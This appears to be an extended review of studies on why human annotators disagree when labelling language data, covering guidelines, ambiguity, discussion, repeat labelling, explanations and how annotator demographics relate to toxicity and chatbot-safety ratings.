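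People's reasons changed more often than such splits would suggest. Riedler and colleagues compared each person's two explanations for the 170 pairs on which the amount or kind of disagreement had changed, 850 comparisons in all. In 157 of them, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason. One researcher sorted all the comparisons, and a second checked 101 of them and agreed on 89%.

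Confidence varied more with agreement than with the type of premise. Whether people saw a caption or a photograph, it averaged about 5.4 out of 6 when all five chose the same label and about 4.7 when they split three to two. So most people who disagreed were fairly sure of their answers. They could still have been wrong, but they don't seem to have been guessing for lack of information.

### Strict rules for hate speech

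Röttger and colleagues compared descriptive and prescriptive annotation by having three randomly assigned groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were contentious, since three earlier annotators had split two to one on each. The descriptive group gave their personal feelings, and the prescriptive group applied detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

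| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (for more than two annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines, rather than the request for an objective judgement, increased agreement. The control group, which was asked for an objective judgement without the detailed guidelines, agreed no more than the descriptive group. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on, so the control annotators had probably fallen back on their own views.

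The more common label made up about 83% of the prescriptive group's labels and about 80% in the other groups, so the guidelines didn't raise agreement by leading people to give nearly every post the same label. These percentages can be calculated from the two scores, which together determine how much agreement to expect by chance and therefore how lopsided the labels were.

The experiment is also good evidence that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the original disagreement. If every post had one correct label under the guidelines and people made mistakes independently, 94% agreement would mean each person mislabeled about 3% of posts. The descriptive group came from the same pool of workers, and although long guidelines may make people more careful, it's probably not by enough to explain a difference of 20 percentage points.

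Guidelines can raise agreement without helping annotators discover which posts are really hateful. A rule to label a post hateful whenever it has an even number of words, for example, would produce high agreement. Some rules do help annotators correct mistakes. An annotator given a list of coded insults may recognise one in a post and admit that their earlier label was wrong. Other rules only specify which standard to apply, and annotators can follow them without changing their minds about whether a post is hateful.

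One way to tell these apart would be to ask the prescriptive group afterwards for their personal views. If their views were as divided as the descriptive group's, the guidelines would have standardised the labels without resolving the underlying disagreement. Röttger and colleagues didn't report such a test. They say that prescriptive guidelines encode "one specific belief" and don't claim to have uncovered the truth.

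Jayaweera and Dorr argue that disagreement caused by gaps in guidelines tells us little about real differences in interpretation, since clearer instructions can usually remove it, whereas ambiguity comes from the text itself. But in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, clear instructions removed most of the disagreement about a question on which people have different values. Instructions can also hide ambiguity. If a rule says that both sentences always describe the same event, the pair about boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic becomes a contradiction, even though the sentences have as many readings as before. So removing a disagreement with better instructions doesn't show that poor instructions caused it. Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no established method separates disagreement caused by gaps in guidelines from disagreement caused by ambiguity.

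No guidelines cover every case, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may disagree even in criminal law. Short rules leave more cases undecided than long ones, as Chen and Zhang found when they had small groups of workers discuss disputed items and write guidelines for future annotators. Adding five of these guidelines to the toxicity task and six to the word task did not significantly change disagreement across all the items.

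On the most disputed tenth of items, disagreement did fall, by 11% for comments and 22% for word pairs. But this tenth was only five items in each task, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time. Still, adding context to the same items produced no significant fall, so the guidelines probably had some effect. The guidelines also made people less sure about the disputed word pairs, perhaps by drawing attention to connections they hadn't considered.

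The wording of the guidelines helps explain the limited effect. Under one guideline, statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic, which settles only a few comments. Under another, condescending statements are likely to be toxic, so annotators who had disagreed about "toxic" could now disagree about "condescending".

### Rewriting ambiguous sentences

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) changed the text and kept the instructions the same. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, includes sentence pairs whose label depends on how the reader interprets an ambiguous sentence. For each interpretation, people with training in linguistics rewrote the ambiguous sentence so that it could only be read that way.

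Nine online workers labelled each ambiguous pair. They then read the ambiguous sentence by itself and said which of three candidate interpretations were possible. Finally, they labelled the pair again with each interpretation in place of the ambiguous sentence.

| Original pair | Labels for the original | Labels for one rewrite | Labels for the other rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Anna are married. / They are not a couple. | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | "both married": 7 neutral, 2 entailment | "married to each other": 9 contradiction |
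| In March, a couple plan a wedding for "next December". / They plan it for next year. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | "December next year": 9 entailment | "the coming December": 9 contradiction |
| I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. / The cat was not hit. | 7 neutral, 2 contradiction | "I'm worried": 9 neutral | "I'm sorry to share that": 9 contradiction |

Kappa was 0.12 for the originals and 0.67 for the rewrites. By itself, this increase would be weak evidence that ambiguity caused the disagreement, because a rewrite can make people agree whatever caused them to disagree. Liu and colleagues give an example from a test of ChatGPT, with the premise "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" and the hypothesis "He follows his dreams". ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and the opposite to the other. Annotators would probably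 agree on the label for either version. Similarly, adding "and that isn't many" to the sentence about forty thousand people in the stadium would remove a disagreement about standards.

The question about possible interpretations provides better evidence. Workers accepted the intended readings 96.7% of the time, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every intended reading of a sentence. So people who had chosen different labels could usually see both readings once somebody pointed them out, and they mostly agreed about which label went with each. We would expect both results if the sentences were ambiguous. Ambiguity would also explain the result from the dialogue about the engine and the boxcar, where only half the students marked both readings without being shown them.

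To check whether some workers were accepting whatever they saw, Liu and colleagues gave most sentences a third interpretation, made by machine-translating the original into Yoruba and back. Workers accepted these 46.7% of the time. So they did reject some, but we can't tell how often they wrongly accepted one, because some of the translations were accurate paraphrases.

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs for their ambiguity, so the experiment can't show how much disagreement in ordinary datasets is due to ambiguity. The possible readings of a sentence also aren't always obvious. Four of the researchers separately judged which labels were possible for 50 pairs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for entailment and 0.62 for contradiction, but only 0.44 for neutral.

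### Letting annotators argue

A short conversation should resolve a disagreement when one annotator has noticed a detail that the others missed, but it should help less when people have different definitions or tastes. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 316 online workers and two tasks. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The other, which had official guidelines, was to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

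Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and the members argued by text chat under invented names. Afterwards each person privately chose a label again or called the case irresolvable. A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. Some people dropped out, which left 206 groups of three and 102 pairs.

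Workers also chose reasons for their disagreement from a list. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when more members blamed personal taste, unclear definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. Other things being equal, the odds of a resolution were about a ninth as high when everyone blamed taste as when nobody did.

This is the expected pattern, but the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to persuade each other may decide that the matter was subjective. The type of task also mattered less than one might expect. Once Schaekermann and colleagues accounted for the other factors, disagreements about sarcasm were no less likely to be resolved than disagreements about where people had lived or died.

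On the 25 sentences about people and places that had an official answer, workers' labels were more accurate after discussion. Accuracy did not improve in this way in two comparison groups of 26 and 24 people, who reconsidered their labels without talking to anyone. One of these groups also saw how others had voted, so neither reconsidering nor knowing that someone disagreed seems to have been enough, although the groups were small.

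When two people disagreed with a third, the group adopted the original majority's label about half the time. Otherwise it chose a different label or reached no agreement, so people didn't simply give in to the majority. But the researchers had offered 50 cents for each case in which the whole group gave the correct answer, which gave workers some reason to agree. For sarcasm there was no official answer to check against, and some of the agreement may have been compromise.

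### Rating replies or choosing between them

With preference data, researchers can also vary the form of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used 720 conversations, each with two possible replies from a chatbot. Two annotators from a group of 33 students judged each conversation in two ways. They rated each reply separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better reply and said whether it was a little better or much better.

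Developers usually collect comparisons because they assume these are more reliable than separate ratings. Here agreement was about the same. A version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the preference implied by a person's ratings matched the one they stated when comparing only 60% of the time. In most of the other cases, they had a preference in one task and none in the other, and about 12% of the time they reversed their choice.

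Annotators also often disagreed on different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of items were ambiguous when people rated replies and 13% when they compared them, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25. The correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two tasks was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous whatever the task, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

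They also replaced the human annotators with pairs of language models, taking each model's preference to be the reply it predicted better. The overlap between the items on which the models disagreed and those on which people disagreed was less than 0.07. The models were small, though, and most pairs agreed so closely that there was little disagreement to compare.

The human results don't fully support the conclusion about task design, partly because the two tasks measure different kinds of disagreement. In one conversation, the user insists on stealing a car. One reply says this is illegal and dangerous and suggests a taxi app, while the other defends the law. A strict annotator might give both replies a 2 and a lenient one might give both a 5. This would count as ambiguous in the rating task, even if both annotators slightly preferred the reply suggesting the taxi app.

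Two annotators per item are also too few to show reliably which items are contentious. Suppose 40% of items are contentious and each has a one-in-four chance of producing a wide gap in either task, while the other items never do. In each task, 10% of the items would then count as ambiguous, but only a quarter of those would also count as ambiguous in the other task. This is the same overlap that Dsouza and Kovatchev found, even though the form of the question makes no difference in this example. To rule this out, they would have needed the same students to repeat one task unchanged, which would show how much their answers vary anyway.

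## Asking annotators for reasons, and asking them again

A label distribution doesn't show why annotators chose a label or whether they would choose it again. To find out, researchers can also leave the task as it is and ask annotators to explain each label as they choose it, or bring them back later to judge the same items again.

### How often people would repeat a label

Suppose the 100 people who split 60 to 40 over whether a comment is toxic come back a month later, having forgotten their answers. If everyone guesses afresh, with a 60% chance of choosing toxic each time, the chance that a person's two labels match is

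$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

If instead 60 people firmly believe that insults to politicians are toxic and 40 firmly believe they aren't, almost everyone will repeat their label. The second round splits about 60 to 40 in both cases, so the totals don't distinguish them.

| Source of the split | Share of people who repeat their label |
|---|---|
| Everyone guesses afresh, with a 60% chance of choosing toxic | 52% |
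| 20 people always choose toxic and 80 click at random | 60% |
| Readers of "What an idiot" take whichever meaning occurs to them that day | 52% |
| 60 people know a coded insult and 40 don't | Nearly 100% |
| People apply fixed personal standards | Nearly 100% |

A high repeat rate is good evidence that annotators aren't guessing, but they may also repeat their answers because they consistently misunderstand the task, as with the colour-blind annotators. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts annotators' stable biases and unclear instructions as sources of systematic disagreement, and inattention and fatigue as sources of random disagreement. A low repeat rate is also hard to interpret, because both guessing and ambiguity can cause it.

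Asking for reasons can help show why the 40 people chose "not toxic". Those with a lenient standard might write that politicians have to put up with insults, while those who missed the code would probably call the comment harmless.

A repeat rate also means little until someone compares it with agreement between people. Let *q* be the chance that a particular person labels the comment toxic on any one occasion. If people's answers on different occasions are independent, then

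$$R-A=2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where *R* is the average repeat rate, *A* is the chance that two different people agree, and the variance is taken across people. If everyone has the same *q*, people agree with their own earlier answers no more often than they agree with strangers. With fixed standards, *q* is 1 for 60 people and 0 for the other 40. The variance is then 0.24, which raises the repeat rate from 0.52 to 1.

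### Explanations written with the label

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain their own labels. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations by 48 native English speakers for 122 MNLI pairs, with at least ten people judging each pair. Annotators could choose several labels and had to say when each would apply. They call an explanation "ecologically valid" if the person who wrote it also chose the label. The writers for e-SNLI, a larger collection, instead explained the label that SNLI already recorded as correct, whether or not they would have chosen it.

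In one LiveNLI item, the premise is that most pundits agree with George Stephanopoulos that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. The labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction.

Some annotators wrote about the size of the following. One thought "most pundits" could mean a very large number, and another objected that he might have two pundits out of three. Others wrote about its cause, and one of them chose contradiction because a single event wouldn't win anyone a large following overnight. The two groups were answering different questions, and Jiang and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in 28 of the 122 pairs. Jiang and de Marneffe's earlier list had no category for it, so Jiang and colleagues added one, which replaced two categories about people ignoring parts of an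 item.

For 110 of these pairs, Jiang and de Marneffe had already listed possible causes of disagreement from the sentences alone. Those causes matched the annotators' own reasons poorly, with an alpha of 0.30. The change of categories may explain some of the mismatch, and only one researcher sorted the explanations. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on experts to guess why other people disagreed.

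The explanations revealed few clear errors. Six responses, from three pairs, showed that the annotator had misread a sentence, and all six had labels that differed from everyone else's. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because a misreading is only visible if it appears in the explanation, and someone who chose a label carelessly can still think of a plausible reason afterwards. Having to write at least ten words may also have made people more careful than in an ordinary labelling task.

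Annotators varied even on the 12 pairs that MNLI's original annotators had all agreed on. In one pair, the premise says that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original labels were neutral, but entailment received 23% in LiveNLI, partly because annotators reasoned that museums usually draw crowds. Jiang and colleagues take such reasons as a sign of genuine variation. Their wording could also have contributed, since they asked whether the statement was "most likely to be true", a weaker requirement than "definitely correct".

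People can also agree on a label for different reasons. In another pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker had said winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases like this, in about 13% of the pairs.

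*LiTEx* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It sorts explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as the meaning of a word, information missing from the premise, or general knowledge. Of 1,002 e-SNLI items with three explanations each, 613 had more than one kind. But its categories separate "Tall and short are not the same" from "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time", which express much the same thought. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. And since e-SNLI's writers had to defend a given label, their explanations show how many ways it can be justified rather than why anyone would choose it.

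Annotators can also choose different labels for the same reason, as Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* when they applied the same eight categories to LiveNLI. In one pair, an author starts with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't indicate how plausible they were. Another noticed the same gap but chose contradiction, writing, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic."

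Hong and colleagues suggest that annotators can interpret an item the same way and still label it differently. That seems right, but this annotator may also have misunderstood the labels. Someone who thinks "contradiction" means "not stated" will mislabel a whole class of items and repeat those labels in a second round.

Annotators had their own habits of reasoning too. Hong and colleagues compared the four LiveNLI annotators who had the most items in common. One relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. When all four chose the same label, two of their explanations were of the same kind 62% of the time. When they chose three different labels between them, the figure was still 54%.

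### Judging the explanations a month later

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for reasons and then for a second judgement, to separate errors from valid variation. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. In the first round, they labelled 500 pairs drawn at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

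At least a month later, the same four people judged all of these pairs, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They answered yes, no or "I don't know" to whether each explanation made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements in total. This second round took each person about 15 hours, or roughly 28 seconds per judgement.

A label-explanation pair is self-validated if the annotator who wrote it answers yes in the second round, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators do.

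In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (inserts printed in advance) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Author | Explanation | Author's later answer | Other annotators | Self-validated | Peer-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | 3 no | No | No |
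| Neutral | Annotator 1 | The premise says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | 3 yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral | Annotator 3 | The premise doesn't give a maximum price | Yes | 3 yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | No | 2 yes, 1 no | No | Yes |

Annotator 4 seems to have misread cents as dollars. Annotator 2 treated the lowest price as the only price and later withdrew the label, although two other annotators thought the explanation made sense, including annotator 3, who had chosen neutral because the maximum was unknown. So a label that is hard to defend can pass peer validation, perhaps because "makes sense" is a weaker test than "is correct".

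Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error only if none of its explanations is self-validated. By that rule, neutral is valid for the newspaper item, and both entailment and contradiction are errors.

### Counting the errors

VariErr reports its results in several units, which are easy to confuse. If three annotators choose neutral for an item, they produce three label-explanation pairs but only one distinct label.

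| | First round | After self-validation | After peer validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-explanation pairs | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Distinct labels, summed over the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Distinct labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators failed to confirm 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 11%. Under the strict definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6%. This must be a looser count, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. It probably includes every item in which an annotator failed to confirm their own explanation, even if another annotator's explanation kept the label from counting as an error.

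The strict definition makes it hard for a label with several supporters to count as an error. If each explanation had an 11% chance of losing its author's support, independently of the others, 11% of labels with one explanation would be errors, but only about 1% of labels with two. A misreading shared by all four annotators would probably go unnoticed.

The rise in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because discarding labels that most people reject tends to raise agreement whether or not those labels were wrong. In *DeliChess*, a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, trainee annotators' agreement with a reference set of labels also rose, from 65.4% to 92.3%, after they saw the reference and revised their answers. *DeliChess* (2026) treats the second figure as a measure of how they responded to the reference, not of independent agreement.

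The remaining labels are more informative. An average of 1.50 labels per item still had the support of an annotator who had chosen them, and 1.28 had the approval of most of that annotator's peers. One premise reads, in part, "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Annotator 3 chose both entailment and neutral, explaining that the head might be Tommy's or someone else's, and later confirmed both labels. Two others who had chosen only entailment also accepted the explanation for neutral. This is good evidence of ambiguity, and it resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that people usually recognise a second reading once somebody points it out.

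Annotators often stood by unpopular labels too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked VariErr's labels by how many of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators had chosen them for the same item. Of the 100 least popular, only 35 were errors under the strict definition. Approval from the other three annotators was a better guide, since 47 of the 100 labels with the least approval were errors. Both figures are well above the 15% expected by chance, but a team that deleted rare labels would still discard many that the annotators who chose them were prepared to defend.

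### Error, persuasion or conformity

Weber-Genzel and colleagues compare their second round to ordinary adjudication, in which annotators discuss an item and the labels they abandon count as errors. But annotators could have withdrawn a label without having made an error, because a month had passed, they were answering a different question, and they could see everyone else's explanations.

Some withdrawals clearly corrected mistakes. In an item about Jesuits in Asia, annotator 1 chose contradiction but also entailment, explaining that "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker who fails to understand anything, so the explanation may have been meant for another item. All four annotators, including annotator 1, rejected the explanation.

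Another item seems to contain two kinds of withdrawal. The premise is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that such students will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 4 chose contradiction, believing that "savor" means to understand and not to enjoy, but later withdrew that choice, apparently to correct a vocabulary mistake. Annotator 1 had chosen neutral because it wasn't clear that the students would be delighted, but in the second round rejected that explanation and accepted annotator 2's, that "can savor" implies "will be delighted".

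Annotator 1 seems more likely to have been persuaded than to have made an error at first, because annotator 3 had also chosen neutral and still defended it. Conformity doesn't explain the change well, since annotator 1 abandoned the most popular label for one with a single supporter. Peer validation also gives a strange result here, because the only explanation that passes is annotator 1's original one, which annotator 1 no longer accepted.

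Conformity is harder to rule out in the newspaper item. Annotators 2 and 4 each withdrew a label that nobody else had chosen, after seeing two explanations for neutral. Leaving out names would have reduced any pressure to defer to a particular colleague, but annotators could still count the explanations for each label.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning annotators to see only their own explanations, other people's labels, or other people's labels and reasons. Withdrawals among those who saw only their own explanations would suggest second thoughts. Extra withdrawals among those who saw only labels would suggest conformity, and a further rise among those who also saw reasons would suggest persuasion. VariErr had no such comparison groups. Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment included people who saw others' votes without discussing them, but it measured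 their accuracy, not whether they felt pressure to agree.

A withdrawn explanation may also have been a poor argument for a good label. Some labels seem easier to defend than others. Annotators failed to confirm 18% of their own explanations for contradiction and 16% for entailment, but only 6% for neutral. Neutral may be easier to defend because an annotator can nearly always say that the premise leaves something out.

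Peers' judgments can also be biased. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper on LiveNLI, cites research in which people were biased against explanations for labels they disagreed with. If VariErr's annotators shared this bias, some of the peer rejections just repeat the original disagreement over labels.

### Labelling the same item twice

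A simpler check is to have people label the same items again without showing them anyone's reasons. Researchers rarely report doing this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of NLP research and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement. Measuring it would not have made sense for many of the others, but 56 is still a tiny number. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Most had people repeat items in the same session, when they might remember their first answer, and 15 didn't give enough detail to work out the time between the first and second labels.

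Abercrombie and colleagues then chose 50 items from each of four datasets, picking ones on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. They had 16 online workers label these items and then label them again two weeks later.

| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference (NLI) | 58.6% | 72.6% |
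| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People contradicted themselves about 26% of the time, while two different people disagreed about 33% of the time. If the two rounds were independent, as in the formula above, lasting differences between people would account for less than a quarter of the disagreement. People who remembered their first answers would have repeated them more often, so the true share could be smaller still. This result covers only contentious items and a small group of workers, but it is a serious problem for anyone who treats a single label as a person's settled view. High confidence, like that of Riedler and colleagues' annotators, doesn't show that people would repeat their labels.

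A few careless workers can't explain the result, since even the most consistent of the 16 repeated only 81.5% of their labels. The least consistent repeated 67.5%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that the typical annotator rating chatbot answers was routinely inconsistent across prompts that were similar but not identical.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use repeat labels to tell subjective items from ambiguous ones. They suggest that an item is subjective if annotators disagree with one another but each repeats their own label. If annotators are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. They expected tasks about offence and sentiment to show more stable differences than the two linguistic tasks, but the gap between annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other was widest for inference,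 at 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for offensive language.

To check the scheme, two researchers with backgrounds in NLP and computational linguistics read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These marks were not significantly related to either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). The experiment therefore doesn't support the scheme, but it was a weak test. The researchers had low agreement on which items were subjective or ambiguous, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Each item also had only 16 repeats, so a typical repeat rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

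The scheme has a more basic problem that better data wouldn't fix. Annotators who don't know a coded insult disagree with those who do, and each group gives the same label when asked again, so a difficult item would look subjective.

Slight preferences seem to be especially unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they often did not prefer it the second time, so the researchers tested their models only on cases where someone had called an answer much better. This gives cleaner data but leaves out the cases on which people have no strong preference.

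A changed label may also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Average agreement (alpha) between a person's two sets of labels was only 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different people.

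Some of the changes looked like learning. For example, when people dropped the vague technique "liking", they most often replaced it with the more specific "labeling". Language models also did slightly better when trained on the later labels. But agreement between annotators barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327, and there were no official answers to check against, so it is hard to say how much of the change was progress.

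Changes can be systematic without being improvements. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The labels came in much the same order, but the sequence started one step earlier or later. An agreement score would count many separate changes, although a single shift in where the sequence began could have produced most of them.

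## Comparing who the annotators are, in toxicity and safety data

Several teams that collect toxicity or safety labels also ask annotators about their age, gender, race, politics or experience of abuse, and then test whether the answers predict the labels.

### What a gap between groups can show

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 50% of the other would call a comment toxic, which is 60% overall. If everyone clicked at random or made mistakes equally often, both groups would split the same way. A gap too large to be a coincidence is therefore evidence that something about the people affects the label.

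Groups of annotators may label the same text differently for reasons other than their values. One group may be more likely to know a coded insult or to read an ambiguous phrase in a particular way, or it may contain more careless people.

Most of the disagreement can still be within the groups. In this example, the groups differ by 20 percentage points, but two people from the same group agree 54% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 50% for two people from different groups.

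### Political attitudes and racist beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five had anti-Black content, five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants then answered questions about their identity and attitudes, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

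The table gives correlations between these answers and each person's average rating for a type of post. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

| Annotator characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated for racism | AAE posts, rated for racism | Posts with swearwords, rated for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
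| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Participants' scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between them in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation for the African American English (AAE) posts. Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did, averaging 3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or how offensive they found the AAE posts.

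In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, while conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive and more racist.

Conservatives were therefore not uniformly more lenient or more severe. But carelessness could produce a similar pattern. People who click at random give middling ratings on average, which are too low for posts most people find offensive and too high for harmless ones. They also get middling scores for racist beliefs, which puts them above people who firmly reject such beliefs.

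Carelessness probably explains little of the result. Sap and colleagues used three attention checks. Careless annotators should also have rated the harmless posts with swearwords as more offensive, but racist beliefs had no significant correlation with those ratings.

The strongest correlation is also less surprising than it looks. One of the anti-Black posts reads "Where is white history month?" A person who denies that racial inequality exists is quite likely to find that a fair question, so rating the post is almost the same as answering the questionnaire again. The correlation is good evidence that many low ratings were sincere, but it reveals little about why people hold the underlying belief.

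### Twenty comments each

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them. That figure is low partly because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more of the kinds of comment that had divided people in a trial.

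They then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | × 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | × 1.48 |
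| Parent | Not a parent | × 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | × 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | × 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | × 0.78 |
| Conservative | Liberal | × 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | × 0.95 (not significant) |

If someone who isn't LGBTQ+ would call 30% of the comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would call about 41% toxic. That is a substantial difference, but LGBTQ+ people could still often disagree with each other.

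Conservatives and liberals hardly differed in Kumar and colleagues' study, although politics mattered a good deal in Sap and colleagues' results. The mixture of comments may explain this, because a person who rates anti-Black posts as less toxic than other people do, and posts in AAE as more toxic, could still have an ordinary average across a random selection. Kumar and colleagues also accounted for religion separately, which may have absorbed some of the effect of politics.

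The figures for personal experience are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that participants rated the comments before reporting whether they had been targets of toxic comments. Rating many comments as toxic might have made some participants more likely to remember being targets.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

In most toxicity datasets, different people rate different comments, so a group may seem strict because its members happened to see worse comments. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this by having 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation. That left 104 raters, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black,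 Latino and white raters and a smaller multiracial group.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its results with a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

If race made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in roughly 2% to 4% of conversations, or about ten of the 350. Since Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an example, the gap is weak evidence by itself. Still, it would not be surprising if Black Americans took a mention of lynching more seriously.

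Even here, people in the same group often disagreed. If "safe" and "unsure" count as one answer, two Black raters would agree about 58% of the time, two white raters about 54%, and a Black and a white rater about 44%.

The way DICES combines answers may add to the disagreement. Raters answered 16 questions about each reply, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single yes made their overall rating "unsafe". A rater with a 1% chance of mistakenly answering yes on any one question would mark about 15% of safe replies as unsafe.

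Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with ratings of 990 other conversations, some from raters who lived in India. In a model that treated each characteristic separately, the odds of a less safe rating were about three times as high for South Asian raters as for white raters, and about half as high for East Asian raters as for white raters. The model did not account for country, so part of the difference between South Asian and white raters may reflect where they lived.

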